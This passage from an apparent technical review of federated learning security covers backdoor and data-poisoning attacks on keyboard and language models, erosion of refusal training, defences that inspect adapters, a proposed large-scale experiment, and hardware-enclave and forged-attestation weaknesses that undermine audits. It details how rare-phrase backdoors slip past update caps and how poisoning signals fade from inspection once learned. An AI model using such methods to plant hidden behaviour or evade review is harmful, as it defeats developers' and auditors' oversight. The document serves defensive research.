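Suppose the digit model keeps a score for each style of 7 and gives the attacker's answer once that score reaches 1. With 30 participants and a cap on each update, each participant can move a score by at most a thirtieth per round. If ten honest participants have ordinary 7s in their data, they lower the score for that style by much more than the attacker can raise it. If nobody else has a European 7, the attacker raises the score for that style by a thirtieth every round, and it reaches 1 after 30 rounds.

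An honest participant who is the only one to write 7s a certain way would move the model by the same small steps as an attacker, and the developer wants the model to learn from that person. A cap on update size tight enough to block the attacker would block the honest participant too. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a cap can't stop this kind of attack without damaging the model's ability to learn unusual examples. In an extreme test, their attacker used images of random noise, and the models memorised them almost perfectly in under 100 rounds.

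Attackers can add an artificial mark to common inputs instead of looking for naturally rare ones. When the researchers marked the common images, those images behaved like rare ones, and the backdoor's success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on photos. Most backdoors in the research literature use such a mark or phrase.

Controlling the device's software also gives an attacker less of an advantage when the backdoor targets rare inputs. An attacker who only poisoned the data was at least half as successful as one who edited the update directly. This makes proofs of training and enclaves less useful against such backdoors, because their main benefit is to force attackers to work through the data.

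The results fit the earlier tests on text, where caps worked less well than on digits. Almost any phrase of five or six words is rare, so an attacker has far more rare targets to choose from on a keyboard than on a digit reader.

### How long a real attacker would need

The attacker in these experiments controlled one participant in 30, or 3.3%, a much larger share than anyone is likely to get on phones. That is about 330 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the practical ceiling for break-ins. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that a lasting attack on a large deployment would need more than 1% of devices, or hundreds of thousands of them, and therefore consider such attacks a smaller concern.

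By a rough calculation, an attacker who sends the largest update the cap allows moves an average of 30 updates by a thirtieth of the cap, which adds up to 2.5 times the cap over 75 rounds. The attack on rare photos took 500 rounds at a fortieth of the cap each, which adds up to 12.5 times the cap. By the earlier calculation, attackers who control 0.01% of phones could contribute 0.3 times the cap while a keyboard model trains, so attackers who poison the data on 0.1%, ten times as many phones, could contribute 3 times the cap.

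By this measure, the smaller group falls well short of both experiments, while the larger group slightly exceeds what the digit attack needed. The calculation assumes that the effects of small updates add up, and it ignores differences between the models, so it can't show whether a keyboard is safe. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on a large number of users alone to defeat poisoned data aimed at a rare phrase.

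Lycklama and colleagues expect differential privacy to make rare inputs safer, with trade-offs in accuracy and fairness. But a keyboard model trained this way can still learn a new slang word once thousands of people type it, and the training can't distinguish that word from a phrase an attacker planted on thousands of phones. Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) that the noise added for differential privacy weakens backdoors but can also hide them from defences that inspect updates.

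### Poisoned data with no malicious device

The experiments described so far use small models and an attacker who controls at least one participant. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) instead studies language models in a system where every participant is honest. The attacker publishes poisoned examples on public platforms or contributes them to crowd-sourced collections, and participants train on them without noticing.

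In one simulation, ten participants trained adapters for two 7-billion-weight models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to answer factual questions. When poisoned examples made up 10% of everyone's data, the backdoor worked between 92.8% and 99.5% of the time after 100 rounds. At 2%, it still worked more than 70% of the time. The models' accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

The results were very different when only some participants had poisoned data. With 10% of each affected participant's data again poisoned, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one participant in ten was affected, and more than 60% of the time when four in ten were. The clean updates diluted the poisoned ones, much as they did for common digits.

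The experiments support a milder conclusion than the abstract, which calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Krum and FreqFed, which discard updates that look different from the rest, kept backdoor success close to zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, and lowered accuracy by about one or two percentage points. A third method, FoundationFL, did not stop the backdoor at any level of poisoning where it had taken hold. All of the defences failed once most participants were affected, which is unsurprising because the poisoned updates were then the normal ones.

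Krum and FreqFed both need to examine every participant's update, so neither would work with secure aggregation. Zhao and colleagues did not test a size cap, but it would probably do little here because the affected participants train normally and have no reason to send large updates.

The team also measured how strongly the combined update pointed towards the backdoor. This signal rose quickly, peaked, and then faded once the model had learned the backdoor, because the poisoned examples no longer produced large errors. From then on, the affected participants' updates looked much like everyone else's. A reviewer who began inspecting updates late in training could therefore find nothing unusual even though the backdoor was already in place. (The measurement itself required knowing which participants had the poisoned data.)

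For a keyboard, even 2% is a very large amount of poisoned text, because an attacker would have to change one in fifty examples across the whole population. The attack is more realistic for an assistant that trains on web pages or shared conversations, because one poisoned page can reach many people. Ten participants are also too few to represent a real population of phones, and both models date from 2023.

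### Loss of safety training

Federated training can also make a language model less safe in general. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and later training can undo this. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-weight models became easier to misuse after ordinary centralised training on harmless mathematics, film-review or programming data, and that harmful examples made the problem worse.

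*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes an attack in which malicious participants train on examples of complying with harmful requests. The server has difficulty telling their updates from honest ones. The paper proposes letting training finish and then repairing the shared model with safe examples that the server generates. This requires no access to individual updates, so it would work with secure aggregation.

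Unlike a backdoor, a general loss of safety is easy to detect. The developer can give the finished model a standard set of harmful requests and count the refusals. Extra training in refusing is also a better repair for this problem than for a backdoor, because it may never affect how the model responds to the rare input that triggers hidden behaviour.

*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers honest people whose private data happens to contain abusive or dangerous text. In the simulation, ten participants, two at a time, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, and 40% of the examples were harmful. An automated search for prompts that bypass the model's refusals then succeeded 77% of the time.

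Their defence is a small filter, with 25 million weights, that runs on each device. When it flags a request as unsafe, it pairs the request with a refusal, so the device trains the model to refuse. With the filter, the finished model complied with 14% of harmful requests when asked directly, an easier test than the automated search. The server never reads an adapter, and secure aggregation can stay on. But unless the developer adds some proof that the device used the filter, it protects only against people who are willing to run it.

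### Defences that examine each adapter

Three teams published stronger defences for language models in 2026. All of them depend on access to individual adapters.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian et al., 2026) trains a simple classifier to recognise harmful adapter updates. To get labelled examples, the developer runs some safe and some harmful training before federated training starts. The classifier uses only the updates to the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. During federated training, it estimates how likely each participant's update is to be harmful, and the server gives suspicious participants less weight.

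The tests used ten participants, three per round, and two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. With the larger model and one pair of datasets, an automated judge rated 75.8% of the answers to harmful requests as safe when every participant was honest. This fell to 20.8% when two of the ten participants were malicious and 14.8% when three were. With three malicious participants, the best version of the defence raised the rate to 77.1%, while none of seven existing defences got above 21%. With half of the participants malicious, the defence still kept the rate at about 75%.

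The malicious participants in these tests had harmful data but otherwise trained normally, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who edits an adapter directly. The classifier must also be retrained for each base model, and it relies on every participant's adapter starting from the same random values. Its accuracy falls as training continues and the shared model changes. The best version avoids this by having each participant train a second adapter just for the classifier, which doubled the memory needed from 20.6 GB to 41.2 GB.

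The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the update, which is fairly simple to calculate on hidden values. EIFFeL, which can check any condition on a hidden update, could in principle enforce a limit on the score, though the overhead seems impractical for phones. Tao and colleagues did not try this, and their server reads the updates directly.

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual approach to detecting outliers. In tests with adapters for three 7-billion-weight models, honest updates were scattered because people's data differed, while malicious updates resembled one another because the attackers shared a goal. The server compares every pair of updates by cosine similarity and links those that point in nearly the same direction. It then describes each participant by its position in this network and excludes those whose position is unusual.

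In one set of tests where four in ten participants were malicious, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. FreqFed caught 23% and wrongly excluded 52% of honest ones. It did much better in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, where the poisoned participants followed the protocol and had less poisoned data.

The abstract gives a backdoor success rate consistently below 10%, but some results in the paper are higher. When the model judged whether film reviews were positive, it gave the attacker's answer for 29% to 50% of reviews containing the trigger. It gave that answer about as often without the trigger, so most of those answers were probably ordinary errors. A few backdoors in other tests still worked 15% to 21% of the time.

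FedGraph did much worse against a lone attacker, catching only 30% to 40% of the malicious updates, as one would expect from a method that looks for similarity. However, a lone attacker's backdoor worked only about 10% of the time on average, even without a defence. When attackers enlarged their updates further, the shared model produced meaningless text, which anyone testing it would notice.

Chen and colleagues also tried differential privacy. At $\varepsilon = 3$ it stopped every backdoor but made the model produce nonsense. A lighter form of noise did less damage to the model, but the backdoors still worked 47% to 87% of the time. Ten participants are too few to test this defence well, because averaging their updates does little to reduce the noise. The models also performed poorly even without added noise. With FedGraph, the shared model's uncertainty about each next word fragment was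 roughly equivalent to a choice among 353 equally likely ones. Under plain averaging, the figure was over 250,000.

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, simulated 16 organisations training together without a central server. Each exchanged adapters with three neighbours and averaged them with its own. One attacker planted a backdoor that made models refuse harmless requests. The backdoor spread to participants that had never trained on a poisoned example, and by the last of 24 rounds it worked 78% of the time on the worst-affected one.

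Their defence, CHORUS, has each participant run the adapters it receives and test them in two ways:

- It puts an example of a refusal in the prompt and counts how often the adapter copies it. An adapter with this kind of backdoor copies refusals much more readily than a clean one.
- It collects phrases that the adapter may have memorised, then checks whether showing a phrase makes the adapter more likely to produce it. A clean adapter becomes much more likely to do so, while a backdoored one barely changes, because the phrase was already likely.

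Participants who receive the same adapter share their findings and vote on the copying test. They exclude an adapter from the average if it fails either test. Each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters, but together they missed none. Backdoor success among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. Participants rejected no more than 4.7% of honest adapters. The tests made training three to four times slower.

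CHORUS requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest. Its main tests cover only backdoors that cause refusals, which the copying test is designed to find. Biswas and colleagues did not show that it would detect a backdoor that inserts a false claim or recommends a product.

| Defence | Problem | What it examines | Could secure aggregation stay on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-FedLLM (Tao and colleagues) | Loss of safety training | Each participant's adapter updates | No |
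| FedGraph (Chen and colleagues) | Backdoors | Similarity of every pair of updates | No |
| CHORUS (Biswas and colleagues) | Refusal backdoors | Behaviour of each neighbour's adapter | No |
| FedDetox (Zhu and colleagues) | Unsafe data on honest devices | Training data, on the device | Yes, if devices run the filter |
| Repair after training (*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*) | Loss of safety training | Nothing from individual participants | Yes |

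Of the defences that read adapters, CHORUS may be the easiest to modify for secure aggregation, because it judges an adapter by its behaviour. A developer could run similar tests on the combined adapter, which secure aggregation reveals. The published detection rates wouldn't apply, because the backdoor would be weaker in the combined adapter and the developer would need a clean adapter for comparison.

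The length of a test would matter too. In the undefended CHORUS simulation, the participants' models looked normal for about twelve rounds before the backdoor took hold and spread quickly. FedGraph's tests lasted at most 20 rounds, so the kind of slow backdoor that Lycklama and colleagues found on rare photos would hardly have started by then.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies tests the situation a phone developer faces. One malicious participant in a group of ten is 10% of the group, a thousand times Shejwalkar and colleagues' upper limit for the share of devices an attacker could break into. The language models tested are too large to train on phones and are several generations old. The defences that worked best had access to information that secure aggregation hides.

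Google's keyboard is a better template. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes models that Google trained for several thousand rounds, and a system that combines secure aggregation with differential privacy. A convincing experiment would use the same protections and a similar number of rounds, with a current language model small enough for a phone. A model with half a billion weights would be reasonable, since Geng and colleagues have trained adapters for a model of that size on real phones.

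The simulation would need at least 100,000 devices to include ten whose software an attacker controls (0.01%) or a hundred with poisoned data (0.1%). The researchers should test those two groups separately, with an enforced cap on every update. The difference between the results would show how much a developer gains from proofs of training or server enclaves.

One team should choose the backdoors, on both common and rare phrases, and another should try to find them without knowing what they are. The second team would receive only the noisy total from each round and the finished model, as a real developer would. The main result should be how well the backdoor works in the model that the developer would release after all the usual tests, which matters much more than its highest success rate during training.

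The experiment wouldn't need cryptography, because secure aggregation doesn't change the sum. The researchers could add the updates normally and withhold the individual ones from the team looking for backdoors. They would have to include the noise, at a level suited to thousands of participants per round. Google's recent keyboard models used 19.5 million contributions each. If simulating one contribution took a second on a data-centre chip, a full run would take about 5,400 chip-hours, which a large company could easily afford to repeat for each kind of attack.

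If rare backdoors failed at both attack levels, a developer could reasonably rely on enforced caps and noise, as long as it also kept out fake devices. If they succeeded only when the attacker controlled the software, proofs of training or server enclaves would be worth using. If a hundred phones with poisoned data were enough, neither proofs nor enclaves would prevent the attack, and the developer would have to find the backdoor by testing the finished model or establish where the training data came from.

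## Whether the hardware and the public logs can be trusted

With Google's new training system, people no longer have to take the developer's word for what its servers do. They depend instead on chip makers, on whoever runs the data centre and on whoever reads the public log. The guarantee holds only if all of these are true:

- The processor stops the operator from reading or changing an enclave's memory.
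- Only a genuine processor can sign an attestation, so nobody else has the signing keys.
- The chip maker doesn't help the operator cheat.
- The approved software behaves as its authors intended, whatever the operator feeds it.
- Everyone sees the same log, and somebody competent reads the programs in it.

Daly and colleagues built the system on two enclave technologies, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, and acknowledge that current enclaves have known limitations. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that both the memory protection and the signatures can fail on commercial server chips.

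### Enclaves that leak data

In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) studied how much a company that runs an enclave on AMD hardware could learn about the data inside through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a processor is doing. One application they tested finds common entries in data from many phones, such as browsing histories. Google had deployed a system of this kind. The application's open-source code leaked information about individual users. The maintainers of all the affected projects acknowledged the problem and said they were working on stronger protection.

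The study measures a leak by how much it improves the operator's guesses. Suppose an operator knows that somebody visited one of two websites but has no idea which. A blind guess is right half the time. Differential privacy already allows the published result to improve on that, up to a limit (ignoring $\delta$) of

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

which is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$. If a side channel lets the operator guess correctly 95% of the time, the promised $\varepsilon$ no longer describes what the operator can learn.

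In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) found leaks on all three Intel server processors they tested. A malicious or compromised cloud operator could use software alone to reconstruct what people typed to a language model inside an enclave, without breaking the encryption. In November 2025 the researchers notified Intel and several companies that rely on enclaves for private AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

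Albert Cheu and Adrià Gascón, who help build Google's enclave systems, worked on both studies. It's a good sign that Google's own engineers are looking for these problems and publishing what they find.

### Attestations that anyone could have signed

Other attacks undermine the attestation itself. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, which let them sign a valid-looking attestation for a program running outside any enclave. They could also pass the checks for Nvidia's protected graphics processors without using the protection. On AMD's newest server chips, they broke the enclave's secrecy by extracting secret keys from software inside it.

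The attacker needs physical access to the machine. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 and think a hobbyist could do the same.

In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed another physical attack, Battering RAM, which uses a device costing less than 50 euros. KU Leuven suggests that a state surveillance programme or data-centre maintenance staff could get the necessary access, and warns that the attack would leave no trace. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack lets someone read and alter protected data on Intel machines, and a rogue cloud provider or insider could use it to compromise attestation and tamper with protected software.

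Shen and Qin (2026) showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that somebody who controls the host computer can forge attestations for any firmware version on the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP, using only software and without physical access.

### What the chip makers say

Chip makers mostly answer that they never promised to stop these attacks. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that these physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

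Intel and AMD both put the responsibility for side channels on software developers. Intel's notice, *TDXRay* (2026), recommends following its guidance when writing software for enclaves. AMD's own *TDXRay* notice (2026) describes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope, and offers similar advice.

AMD replied to Shen and Qin that their attack starts from an old flaw, which the company says in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) that it fixed in 2021. It told the researchers that it saw no need for further action. This won't reassure an outside auditor, because a forged attestation can show the firmware as up to date.

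Vendors repair some flaws. *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes one that could let a malicious operator corrupt a program inside an enclave, and AMD has released fixes for it. AMD also released protections against one physical attack in December 2025, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as outside the company's threat model.

An enclave is meant to work without users having to trust the operator, but chip makers leave physical security to the data centre, where the operator employs the guards. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a gap between what vendors protect against and how people use enclaves. The chip makers' choice is still reasonable, because a large cloud company can keep strangers away from its servers. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) lists physical security among the protections for a related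 system. Some blockchain projects have responded to the gap by checking that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or by accepting only processors on an approved list. Those checks help against outsiders, but users still have to trust the facility.

Physical attacks are a bigger problem when the participant under review owns the hardware. A dishonest hospital that trained in an enclave on its own server, as OpenFL allows, would already have physical access. A Gboard participant who controls only a few phones has no such access to Google's data centres, so these attacks wouldn't help them plant a backdoor in the model. The attacks matter for Gboard if the reviewer also has to consider a dishonest developer, a rogue employee or an intruder.

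### Why forged attestations are worse for a safety review

If an operator reads data from a training enclave, users lose the privacy they were promised. But the published program still ran and capped each person's contribution, so an auditor's conclusions about how it trained the model are still correct.

With a forged attestation, the operator could run a different program that has no cap or adds examples of its own. The phones would accept the attestation, and the log would still list the harmless program that the auditor read.

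| Question for the reviewer | If the enclave leaks | If the attestation is forged |
|---|---|---|
| Is users' data still private? | No | Possibly not |
| Did the published program run? | Yes | Unknown |
| Did it cap each contribution? | Yes | Unknown |
| What does the log establish? | Which program ran | Which program was supposed to run |

A leak makes it possible to forge attestations if the leaked data includes a signing key, as it did on the Intel servers. Forged attestations can in turn expose users' data, because Google's key service relies on attestations to decide which machines may decrypt uploads.

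An attack that leaves no trace also casts doubt on earlier results. If an auditor learns in December that somebody could have forged attestations since March, the auditor can't tell from the log which training runs since then were genuine. The auditor can still test the finished models, since those tests don't depend on the enclave.

### Encryption inside the enclave

The people who build these systems don't claim that the hardware alone is secure enough. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding side channels, and say that an ideal system would protect data even when an enclave fails. That is why Google's May 2026 system for collecting statistics uses secure aggregation to keep individual reports encrypted even inside the enclave. To decrypt those reports, an operator who could read the enclave's entire memory would still need help from the committees of phones that hold the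 decryption secrets.

This protects users better than it protects the audit. Google still relies on attestation to show outsiders that the server ran the aggregation correctly. If someone forged the attestation, individual reports should stay hidden, but a reviewer would lose the evidence that the total was right.

The extra encryption also hides individual reports from any check inside the enclave. Suppose 1,000 phones each report whether a safety warning was wrong, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the true total is 30. A compromised phone that should report 0 sends 5,000 instead. A program that can read each report would cap this one at 1 and get 31, but one that can only add encrypted numbers would get 5,030 unless each phone also had to prove that its number was in range. Gascón and Raykova don't mention such proofs in their announcement.

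The same conflict would arise in training. Google's training program can cap each person's influence because the enclave decrypts their examples. With the May 2026 design, phones would have to compute their own updates again, and the server would again need proofs of each update's size to enforce a cap. Gascón and Raykova hope to support more kinds of computation. For now, a developer has to choose between protecting individuals from a hardware failure and letting a program examine what each of them sent.

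Developers can also write enclave software that leaks less, so those checks are still possible. Hornetz and colleagues rewrote the part of a language model's software that had exposed users' text, and found the slowdown acceptable. Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy could partly protect the phone-statistics application. But developers have to do this work separately for each program, and it covers only known leaks.

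An independent relay between phones and servers makes it harder to target one person. Zhang and colleagues explain that an operator who can watch only some machines would need the relay's help to send a particular user's data to one of those machines.

### Who reads the published programs

Daly and colleagues explain how outsiders can read the programs that train Gboard models, but they don't name anyone who has done so. Google announced the system only in October 2026, so it may be too early to expect a published review.

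*SNPeek* is the best example of what such a reader might find. It examined the open-source code behind the phone-statistics application. Publishing the code made that research easier, but the researchers also had to run the program on AMD hardware and measure what information leaked. An auditor who only read the code might have approved the program.

Somebody also has to check the chip's firmware, the built-in software that manages its enclaves. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports that version 1.5 of Intel TDX added 34,862 lines of code to one firmware module. Earlier reviews, one by Google and Intel and another by Microsoft and Intel, had found several vulnerabilities in TDX. AMD published part of its firmware in 2023, and Shen and Qin note that an outside researcher then found several flaws, including typing errors.

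### What independent reviews have covered

More is publicly known about systems that run finished AI models in sealed servers. These systems don't train on people's data, but they rely on similar hardware, and their operators make similar promises.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on data from phones. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes 100 person-days of work by ten consultants, who reviewed the overall design, the encryption, the transparency log and several other components. The review did not cover the AMD enclave platform or the phone apps. The consultants' most notable findings included a timing leak that might identify users under certain conditions, although they considered it hard to exploit.

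Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against rogue employees, and that the data shouldn't be exposed to outsiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They think Google unavoidably has that power because it designs the chips that run the models and controls the service that authorises its servers. In the Gboard training system, AMD and Intel make the processors, and the key service and public log make it harder for Google to change the rules alone.

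When Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025, it published only hashes of the server programs, which don't show what the programs do. Google said it would later let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the code. Trail of Bits, another security firm, lists a further audit of the system, dated September 2026.

Meta commissioned two reviews of the system that processes WhatsApp messages with AI. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, from twelve weeks of work. One issue was that the system couldn't ensure an attestation was recent. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says the high-severity issues could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees, and explains how Meta fixed some of the flaws. It also advises developers never to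 trust data that the attestation doesn't cover. That advice is relevant to Google's training system, which loads settings and starting weights that don't appear in the log.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined controls over the provisioning system that sets up servers for Apple's Private Cloud Compute. The report that Apple (2026) published covers security, processing integrity and confidentiality from May 2025 to April 2026. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) announced in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* in June 2026 that an expanded version would also use a platform built on Google Cloud. Users of that version will also have to trust Google, and the period that Ernst & Young examined ended before the announcement.

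Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that independent researchers can't rebuild Apple's programs from source and get an identical copy. They also have no interface for running their own tests on the models, so they can't independently measure accuracy or bias.

None of these reviews appears to have tested a model for backdoors. Anderson and colleagues' design review included Google's "AI Safety Modules", servers that filter answers that break Google's policies or contain copyrighted material. But the review was about protecting user data, not how well the filters work.

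The other WhatsApp review, by NCC Group (2025), came closest to assessing model safety. It covered the choice of language model, the model's standing instructions, the models that check its output, and the proofs that let outsiders check those instructions against a public record. A developer could record a hash of the model's weights in the same way, so that a safety reviewer could confirm that users were getting the model the reviewer had tested.
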